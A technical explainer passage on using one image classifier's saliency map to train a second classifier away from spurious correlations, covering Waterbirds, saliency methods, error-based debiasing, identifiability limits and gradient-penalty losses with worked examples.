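# Using one classifier's saliency map to train another away from spurious correlations

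## Shortcuts, saliency maps and the basic idea

An image classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a picture, after training on many pictures that people have labelled. It often assigns the right label for a poor reason. If most photographs of ducks in the training set also show a pond, the pond predicts the label "duck" nearly as well as the duck does, so the classifier may rely on the pond and therefore fail to recognise a duck in a car park.

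One family of remedies uses two classifiers. Developers train the first in the ordinary way and let it depend on the pond. They then compute its saliency map (some researchers call it an attribution map), which scores each part of an input by how much the classifier's output depends on it. They use this map in training a second classifier, the one they intend to use, to steer it towards other evidence.

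### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard example is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled each bird by species, so gulls, pelicans and mallards count as waterbirds on either background. In the training set, they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

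The bird's shape is a core feature, since it is part of what the label means. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A shortcut is a spurious feature that a classifier relies on. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, makes a similar distinction, placing spurious correlations in the data and shortcuts in the model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. If a classifier does not use a spurious feature in the dataset, its saliency map will not reveal that feature.

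The pictures alone don't show that the background is spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a developer who wants to sort the same pictures by habitat. For that developer, the background is the relevant feature and the bird is the spurious one. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. In both cases, the developer has to provide information beyond the images and their labels to convey which feature the classifier should use.

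Ordinary training provides no such route. Its name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it chooses the parameters $\theta$ of the classifier that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ measures how far the classifier's output is from that label. Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land account for little more than 1% of the terms in the sum.

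To find failures that average accuracy hides, researchers divide the data into groups of examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four such groups. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. The table below uses invented numbers for a test set of 2,000 pictures in the same 95-to-5 proportions. It compares a classifier that depends only on the background with one that depends only on the bird and misclassifies 6% of the pictures in every group.

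| Group | Pictures | Correct, background only | Correct, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 950 | 950 (100%) | 893 (94%) |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 0 (0%) | 47 (94%) |
| Waterbird on water | 950 | 950 (100%) | 893 (94%) |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 0 (0%) | 47 (94%) |
| All pictures | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 1,880 (94%) |
| Worst group | | 0% | 94% |

A developer who compared the two by average accuracy would pick the wrong one.

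Real classifiers fall between these extremes. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds with ERM, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. It scored 100% in every group on the training images, so the weakness appeared only on new images. After one pass through the training data, the gap was wider, with 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, which is close to the invented background classifier.

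Papers calculate average accuracy differently. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024), the central paper on the technique described here, uses the unweighted mean over the groups, which would give the background classifier in the table a score of 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the same either way.

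As a remedy, Sagawa and colleagues minimised the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. Combined with the same very short training, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.7% to 86.0%. But it requires a group label for every training image, so somebody must record the background as well as the bird. A first classifier's saliency map is appealing largely because it might substitute for these background labels.

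### Clever Hans

Researchers often call a classifier that depends on a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

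Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a classifier with the same weakness. It used Fisher vectors, an image-recognition technique older than deep networks, and was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs. Its test accuracy was excellent, but for some horse pictures the saliency map put most of the weight on the lower left corner, which held a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag.

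The researchers then edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs weakened the classifier's decision considerably, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse". A deep network trained on the same collection had a map centred on the horse and rider, and its output hardly changed when the tag was removed. Test accuracy did not reveal this difference. The edits confirmed what the maps had suggested, and they are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

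### How to compute a saliency map

The simplest map is the input gradient, the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to its input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it from a linear classifier, whose score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w^{\top}x + b$. There the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are

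$$g = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x = x_0}$$

A large value means a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network and no annotation beyond the class labels. For display, Simonyan and colleagues discard the sign and keep the largest magnitude across the colour channels. The sign may be useful for training, since it shows whether raising the pixel's value would raise or lower the score.

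Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$, much as one would multiply a coefficient by a feature value in a linear model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call it a reasonable starting point, but they also show that any map based on the gradient at a single point can miss a feature that matters. Their example is a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but the function is flat from $x = 1$ onwards, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and the input is assigned zero importance.

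Integrated gradients, their alternative, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores of all pixels then sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in output between baseline and input. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, the full change in output. The method needs about 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per image, compared with one for the plain gradient.

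Layer-wise relevance propagation, which produced the map of the horse classifier, starts from the output score and works back through the network. At each layer it divides the relevance $R_j$ of a neuron among the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

The pixel scores again sum to the output. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) notes that the basic version of the method gives the same result as gradient times input in networks that use the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero.

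Grad-CAM differs from all of these in working at a layer inside the network. A convolutional network passes an image through successive layers of filters, and each filter produces an activation map, a small grid of numbers recording where in the image the filter responded and how strongly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that its filters respond to meaningful parts of objects while its grid still preserves their position. The calculation begins by finding how much each activation map $A^k$ matters for class $c$. One takes the derivative of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of the map and averages over the $Z$ cells:

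$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

These averages serve as weights. One multiplies each activation map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces negative results with zero:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

An invented case with two filters and a two-by-two grid makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose that the first filter responds to rippled water and the second to foliage, with activation maps

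$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that the averaged gradients of the "waterbird" score are 0.5 for the first and −0.2 for the second. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.2\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & -0.2 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Setting the negative values to zero leaves only the bottom row, so the map marks the water as the support for "waterbird". Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because they probably belong to other classes, and report that keeping them makes the maps worse at locating objects.

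The map is coarse, a 14 by 14 grid for the networks in Selvaraju and colleagues' paper, and is enlarged to the size of the image. It is also specific to a class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat, whereas the finer pixel-level maps they compared it with looked nearly the same for both animals. They also tested the maps against occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in score. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, compared with 0.220 for the best of the other maps they tried. This agreement is weak, which is one reason to doubt that a changed map always means a changed decision.

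### From the first map to the second classifier

Saliency maps were first made for people to inspect. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine, and it classified only 82% of its test set correctly. Its saliency maps, made with Grad-CAM, centred on faces and hair. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

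In that experiment a person interpreted the map, recognised the shortcut and repaired the data. The two-classifier technique turns the map directly into a training signal:

1. Train the first classifier, usually with ERM on the ordinary labels.
2. Compute its saliency map for the training images.
3. Train the second classifier on the same task, with the map influencing either its loss or the images it receives.

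Some methods finish training the first classifier before starting the second. Mitchell and colleagues train both at once on identical batches of images, so the saliency maps that guide the second classifier change as the first one learns.

Without a person to judge that hair is the wrong evidence for identifying a doctor, the method has to rely on an assumption. Mitchell and colleagues explicitly assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended task, so an unconstrained classifier will learn them and its saliency map will show them. They add that earlier theoretical work proved it impossible to mitigate shortcuts without some prior assumption about the data. If their assumption fails and the first classifier relies mainly on the bird, the same procedure trains the second classifier to rely less on the bird.

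The map can act as a penalty. The second classifier's loss then gains an extra term, an explanation loss, which depends on a saliency map:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}(M_1, M_2)$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ are the maps of the first and second classifiers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. Mitchell and colleagues use input gradients and reward a second map that is the opposite of the first. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) penalises the overlap between two Grad-CAM maps. Its first classifier is a confounder classifier, trained to predict the spurious feature instead of the label, so the spurious feature of each training image must be known. An explanation loss on input gradients requires extra computation, because adjusting the network's weights to change a gradient involves second derivatives.

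Developers can instead mask the images, hiding or replacing the regions that score highly in the first map, and train the second classifier on what is left. This requires no map of the second classifier and no change to the loss, but it removes everything under the mask, including any part of the bird the first classifier used.

The third use is to treat the first classifier's map as a target to copy, when developers have reason to trust that classifier. The explanation loss then falls as the two maps grow more alike. The formula can be the same as for a penalty, with the sign of the comparison changed. The choice between the two depends on whether developers trust the first classifier, and misjudging it does harm in either case.

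The terms "student" and "teacher" can be confusing in this literature, and "first classifier" and "second classifier" are clearer. In most work with paired networks, the teacher is a capable network trained beforehand, and the student learns to imitate it. Mitchell and colleagues deliberately reverse the names. Their student is the first classifier, which picks up the shortcuts, and their teacher is the second, which learns not to copy the student.

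### The benchmarks

Besides Waterbirds, four datasets recur in this literature.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour, blond or dark, as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The study's ERM classifier had an accuracy of 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group.

In Coloured MNIST, the spurious feature is a colour added to handwritten digits. The colour is on the digit itself, so the core and spurious features occupy the same pixels.

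Spawrious contains synthetic pictures of four dog breeds against six kinds of background, such as desert, snow and beach. It comes in easy, medium and hard versions. A breed in its one-to-one tasks might appear on dirt in training and on a beach in testing. In the many-to-many tasks, a breed might appear on dirt and snow in training, then on a beach and in a jungle in testing.

In UrbanCars, the label is "urban" or "country", and there are two spurious features, the background and an object that appears alongside the car. A classifier can therefore stop relying on one shortcut and still use the other.

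The position of the spurious feature matters for any method that uses a saliency map. In Waterbirds and Spawrious, the core feature is on the animal and the spurious feature is around it, so a map that scores locations can in principle tell them apart. Such a map cannot separate them in Coloured MNIST, and in CelebA the signs of gender are spread across the face, which the hair frames.

Scores on benchmarks with the same name are not always comparable either. Medina and colleagues changed the group proportions in Waterbirds and CelebA, and their ERM classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 23.7% on Waterbirds, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. A gain over ERM therefore has to be judged against the ERM score in the same paper.

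## What the first classifier learns and what its map adds

The technique needs a first classifier that depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature, and a spurious correlation in the training data does not guarantee this. Nam, Cha and colleagues showed this in *Learning from Failure* (2020), using a version of Coloured MNIST in which colour and digit matched in 99% of the training images. A network trained to identify the digit scored only 50.3% on test images where the two were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. A network trained to identify the colour scored 99.97%, practically the same as after unbiased training. Nam and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended one.

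### Why easy features come first

The difference appeared early in training. When the digit was the target, the loss on images with the usual colour quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only once the network had fitted the others. When colour was the target, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, offer a mathematical account of this, on which they base a method called SPARE. They treat each example as the sum of a core feature $v_c$, a spurious feature $v_s$ and random noise, and study a network with two layers. In its first training steps such a network behaves almost like a linear model. Leaving out small error terms and constants common to both features, their contributions to the output after $t$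 steps are

$$f_t(v_c) \propto t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad f_t(v_s) \propto t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $n_c$ the number in class $c$. Of the examples with the spurious feature, $n_{c,s}$ belong to class $c$ and $n_{c',s}$ to the other class. The spurious feature's contribution therefore grows with the product of its squared magnitude and the strength of its correlation with the class.

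Suppose 950 of 1,000 waterbirds and 50 of 1,000 landbirds are on water. The fraction is 1,000/2,000, or 0.5, for the bird and 900/2,000, or 0.45, for the water. The water therefore contributes more than the bird if its squared magnitude is more than about 1.11 times the bird's. If 750 of the waterbirds and 250 of the landbirds were on water, that threshold would be 2 times.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a similar condition from a different model of the data. In their analysis the network learns the spurious feature first if

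$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label, and $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the two features. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the threshold is again a ratio of 1.11. Both analyses simplify how real networks train, but Fazla and Hashemi also measured the effect in a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. They separated the bird from the background in pictures of landbirds on land and recorded the network's output for each part during training. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird.

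The spurious feature's early lead could disappear with more training. Yang and colleagues show that for the lead to last, the spurious feature must have less noise relative to its magnitude than the core feature. The network can then bring the loss on most examples close to zero by relying on the spurious feature, which leaves little training signal for learning other features from those examples.

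"Strength" and "magnitude" are easy to define in a formula but hard to measure in a photograph. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore separated two properties of a feature: predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, and availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They generated examples from two numbers, one core and one spurious, and embedded both in a 100-dimensional input. Multiplying one of the numbers by a constant made it more available without making it more predictive. They then compared the trained networks' decisions with those of the statistically optimal classifier.

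When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive than the other. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 likewise relied too much on the larger shape. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may partly explain why classifiers use them. On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues made the background less available by enlarging the bird, or by removing patches or colour from the background. Each change improved accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background.

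Availability also matters in text. If all the code in a dataset has Spanish comments and all the prose is in English, a classifier can tell code from prose by language alone, and the language is evident in almost every line.

### How to strengthen the reliance

Developers who want a clear map of the shortcut can deliberately weaken the first classifier. The simplest way is to stop training early. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM classifier relied on the background far more after one pass through Waterbirds than after full training.

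The best time to stop training the first classifier varies. On the standard benchmarks, SPARE uses the network's output after one or two epochs (passes through the training data). In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) got their best results on Waterbirds by training the first classifier for 40 to 60 epochs. Timing can also determine which shortcut a method corrects. Yang and colleagues applied Just Train Twice to UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts. When they stopped training the first classifier after one epoch, the final classifier lost 8.1 points of accuracy on unusual backgrounds and 13.3 on unusual objects. When they stopped after two, it lost 23.3 and 5.3 points respectively.

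Another option is a network too small to learn the core feature. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, argue that a very simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut. They took all 45 pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and added an artificial shortcut to 30% of the training images. In one version, the shortcut was a line of three pixels in the corner, red for one class and blue for the other. Their small network had one convolutional layer with four filters and a classification layer. When training the large network, they weighted each image by $1 - p(y \mid x)$, the probability that the small network misclassified it, so that the large network would learn less from images the small one classified well.

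These weights distinguished images with the line from images without it 91.5% of the time. Weights from a large first network reached 70.0%, which is no better than calling every image normal, since 70% of the images were normal.

But small networks do not always rely more on shortcuts. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had almost no bias towards the more available feature, and that adding depth increased the bias. The two experiments differ in what a small network could learn. In Hermann and colleagues' main experiments, even a linear model could extract both features, whereas a network with four filters is poorly suited to recognising a cat. Low capacity probably helps only when it prevents the network from learning the core feature. On Waterbirds, Mitchell and colleagues found that the architecture of the first classifier made little difference.

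Nam and colleagues instead change the loss. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. They replace it with generalised cross-entropy, which other researchers had developed for data with wrong labels:

$$\text{GCE}(p, y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{GCE}}{\partial\theta} = p_y^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

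The parameter $q$ lies between 0 and 1, and the loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0. As the second formula shows, the loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by $p_y^{\,q}$, which is close to 1 for an example the classifier already gets right and close to 0 for one it gets badly wrong.

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.81 for a waterbird on water and 0.04 for a waterbird on land. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct label's score has size $1 - p_y$, so the two images contribute 0.19 and 0.96. The waterbird on land has five times the influence, which gradually forces the classifier to rely on the bird. With $q = 0.5$, the factors $p_y^q$ are 0.9 and 0.2, and the contributions become 0.17 and 0.19. With $q = 1$, the contributions are 0.15 and 0.04, so the waterbird on water has four times the influence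 of the waterbird on land.

*Learning from Failure* trains its first classifier this way throughout training. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) combines the loss with early stopping and reports better results than with ordinary cross-entropy and the same short training. With the same aim, Fazla and Hashemi give more weight after each epoch to the examples with the lowest loss.

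### Errors and losses compared with maps

Most of these methods use the first classifier, without a saliency map, to find exceptions to the spurious correlation, then give those examples more weight when training the second classifier.

Just Train Twice collects the training images that the first classifier gets wrong and repeats them many times in the second classifier's training data. On Waterbirds, this error set included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). They made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of all training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% with ERM to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

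The particular images in the error set hardly mattered, provided that they came from the same groups. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image with a random one from its group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The errors were useful as a rough substitute for group labels.

*Learning from Failure* uses losses, which give every example a graded score. It trains both classifiers together and weights each example for the second by

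$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

where $f_B$ is the first classifier and $f_D$ the second. If an exception has a loss of 3 under the first and 1 under the second, its weight is 0.75. A typical image with losses of 0.1 and 0.9 has a weight of 0.1. On Coloured MNIST with 99.5% of the colours matching, this raised accuracy on images with unrelated colours from 35.3% to 63.4%. The gain is not universal: Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 0% for the same method on a five-class version of the dataset.

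A saliency map ranks the parts of each input, while errors and losses rank only whole examples. If a classifier gets a waterbird on land wrong, a developer cannot tell from the error alone whether the cause was the foliage, the lighting or an unusual pose. A map can narrow down the cause, and it is available for every image, including those the classifier gets right. Losses have an advantage in Coloured MNIST, where digit shape and colour occupy the same pixels, because a high loss can still pick out a digit with an unusual colour.

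Saliency maps have their clearest advantage over error-based methods when the spurious correlation is perfect. Mitchell and colleagues encoded the correct label in the upper left corner of every image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A network trained with ERM reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so an error-based method would have had no errors to use. Stopping training earlier would have produced some errors, but the code would still have matched the digit in those images, so repeating them could not have taught a second classifier to prefer the digit.

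The input gradients were still informative. They were concentrated in the upper left corner, which the network relied on, since its accuracy fell to 85% on ordinary digits without the code. At 85%, the network had still learned a good deal about the digits themselves, so it relied only partly on the code even though the code was a perfect shortcut.

### What the data cannot determine

The gradients in that experiment showed that the classifier relied on the corner, but not that this was a mistake. The images, labels and map would have been the same if the task had been to read the code.

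Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this problem is general. In their example, a dataset contains images of the digits 0 and 1 in red or green, and each image has one of two labels. Shape and colour each point to one label, and the four possible combinations occur in these proportions:

| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
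| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Shape matches the label in 75% of the images and colour in 85%. Suppose half the images came from each of two sources. Shape could be the core feature, matching the label 75% of the time in both sources, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Or colour could be the core feature, matching the label 85% of the time in both, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Pooling the sources gives exactly the table above in either case. Their theorem shows that for any dataset in which the spurious feature is related to the label, some other division into core and spurious features would have produced the same data.

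Training on the pooled images would produce the same first classifier and the same map, apart from random variation, whichever of the two features is spurious. The map therefore adds no information about which one it is. That information comes from the assumption that the first classifier relies on the spurious feature.

Lin and colleagues tested several methods on both versions, using test images in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Environment inference uses a biased first classifier to estimate which source each image came from. Invariant risk minimisation is given the sources and searches for a rule that is optimal in every source.

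| Method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, sources known | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference relied on shape in both cases, so it did well in the first column but not the second. Only the method with information about the sources did well in both. Lin and colleagues suggest that information that is easier to get, such as the time or place of recording, can sometimes serve the same purpose.

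Many methods that train without group labels still get this information from a validation set, which is a set of examples kept apart for choosing settings such as the number of epochs. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% for Just Train Twice and from 78.0% to 44.1% for *Learning from Failure*. Mitchell and colleagues also choose their settings by worst-group accuracy, so somebody must still label the backgrounds of the validation images.

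### When the core feature is easier

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) give a clear case in which the usual assumption fails. They placed one small picture above another and treated the lower one as the core feature and the upper one as spurious. After training a ResNet-18 on pairs that always agreed, they tested it with the upper picture blanked out.

When the lower picture was a coat or a dress and the upper one a handwritten 0 or 1, accuracy without the upper picture fell to 50.8%, about chance, because the network had relied on the digit. When the upper picture was instead a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than the clothes, accuracy without it was 99.0%. The network did not rely on the upper picture in this second dataset, even though the spurious correlation was perfect in both.

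With the two-classifier technique, the first classifier's map would mark the upper picture in the dataset with digits, and training against that map would lead the second classifier to use the clothes, as intended. In the dataset with vehicles, the first classifier already uses the clothes, so its map would mark them. The same training would then push the second classifier towards the vehicles, which predict the label just as well in the training data. The developer would not see the mistake in the second classifier's training loss or in its accuracy on new images with the same correlation. Masking the marked region would be worse, since only the vehicles would remain.

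The damage depends on whether the second classifier can switch to another feature. On ordinary MNIST, with no added shortcut, Mitchell and colleagues' method reduced accuracy only from 99% to 97%. This suggests that the method does little harm on datasets without a spurious feature, but it doesn't cover datasets with a spurious feature that is harder to learn.

The network's architecture also affects which features are easier to learn. Murali and colleagues describe a task of classifying digits as even or odd, where images of one class have a white patch in the left corner and images of the other have it in the right. A network that processes patches of the image without regard to their position cannot use this clue, while a fully connected network learns it and fails when the patch moves. If the two classifiers have different architectures, the first one's map may not show the shortcut that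 the second would learn.

Murali and colleagues propose monitoring the layer at which a network's classification of an image settles, because settling in a very early layer indicates an easy feature. In their experiments, this revealed the harmful spurious features within two epochs of training. But a classification based on an easy core feature would settle early too, so someone still has to judge whether the feature is spurious.

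A more direct check is to test the first classifier on images where the suspected shortcut conflicts with the label. If it does well on waterbirds on land, its map probably marks the bird, and training against that map is a mistake. The check may not need many labels. Just Train Twice still reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to 119 images, but fell to 76.0% when they halved that set.

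## Gradient penalties, from annotated masks to sets of classifiers

When someone can mark which part of an input should not matter, one classifier is enough, because the loss can include its saliency map directly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced this method in *Right for the Right Reasons* with a medical example. A model for pneumonia patients had learned that asthma lowered the risk of returning to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had given patients with asthma better care, so they did well in the data. A doctor would recognise this mistake, and the method lets developers use such knowledge during training.

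### A mask over the gradients

The annotator supplies a mask $A$, in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ of example $n$ (a pixel, say) should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy and the last discourages large weights. The middle term is the explanation loss. It takes the input gradient of the summed log probabilities, drops everything outside the mask, and adds up the squares of the rest.

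Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients in the relevant places instead. They decided against it because a classifier's gradients are often small far from its decision boundary, even for the pixels it relies on, and the right size isn't known in advance. They also chose to penalize gradients rather than delete the masked pixels, since an annotator's mask may be imprecise.

The weight $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose. Developers usually pick such settings by accuracy on a validation set, but if that set contains the same spurious correlation as the training data, a classifier that uses the shortcut scores higher. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the explanation loss are about equal, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. Being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but with a far larger value the network failed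 to learn from the labels and did no better than guessing.

### Why training needs a gradient of a gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights using the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. Here the loss already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, so training has to differentiate twice.

A network with two inputs and one hidden unit is small enough to work through by hand. Let $x_1$ describe the background and $x_2$ the bird, and let the score be

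$$s = v\cdot\max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$$

with invented weights $v = 2$, $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$. Suppose that the hidden unit is active and that the mask covers the background. One training step for the penalty then runs as follows:

1. Compute the score from the inputs, as usual.
2. Work back from the score to the inputs. The gradient is $vw_1 = 6$ for the background and $vw_2 = 2$ for the bird.
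3. Square the masked part to get the penalty, $P = (vw_1)^2 = 36$.
4. Differentiate $P$ with respect to the weights. This gives $2v^2w_1 = 24$ for $w_1$, $2vw_1^2 = 36$ for $v$, and 0 for $w_2$.

A step of size 0.01 against these derivatives changes $w_1$ to 2.76 and $v$ to 1.64. The background's gradient falls from 6 to about 4.5, as intended, but the bird's also falls, from 2 to 1.64, because both features pass through $v$. The cross-entropy term has to make up for this by raising $w_2$, since the penalty only discourages use of the background and contains no information about the bird.

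For a general network with input gradient $g$, the fourth step is

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial\theta} = 2\sum_d A_d\,g_d\,\frac{\partial g_d}{\partial\theta}, \qquad \frac{\partial g_d}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_d}$$

The second derivative has one entry for every pair of a pixel and a weight. Ross and colleagues' network for handwritten digits had 784 pixels and about 41,000 weights, so there were about 32 million entries per image. Automatic differentiation software avoids writing them all out by backpropagating through the backward pass in the second step. Drucker and Le Cun, who used such a penalty in 1992 to shrink input gradients everywhere, called the procedure double backpropagation.

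The extra pass takes time and requires keeping the intermediate results of the first backward pass in memory. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, found that training with such a penalty took about 1.5 times as long as training the same networks without it.

Input gradients are still much faster to compute than some other explanations. LIME perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. On a laptop, it took 1.54 seconds per digit, compared with 0.000045 seconds for a gradient. At those speeds, explaining all 60,000 MNIST training images once would take more than a day with LIME and under three seconds with gradients. Of the two, only gradients are practical for a loss that needs a new map at every training step.

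### Toy colours and decoy digits

Ross and colleagues tested the masked loss on a dataset of five-by-five-pixel images with four possible colours. In one class, the four corners all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so a network could classify perfectly using the corners alone or the top row alone.

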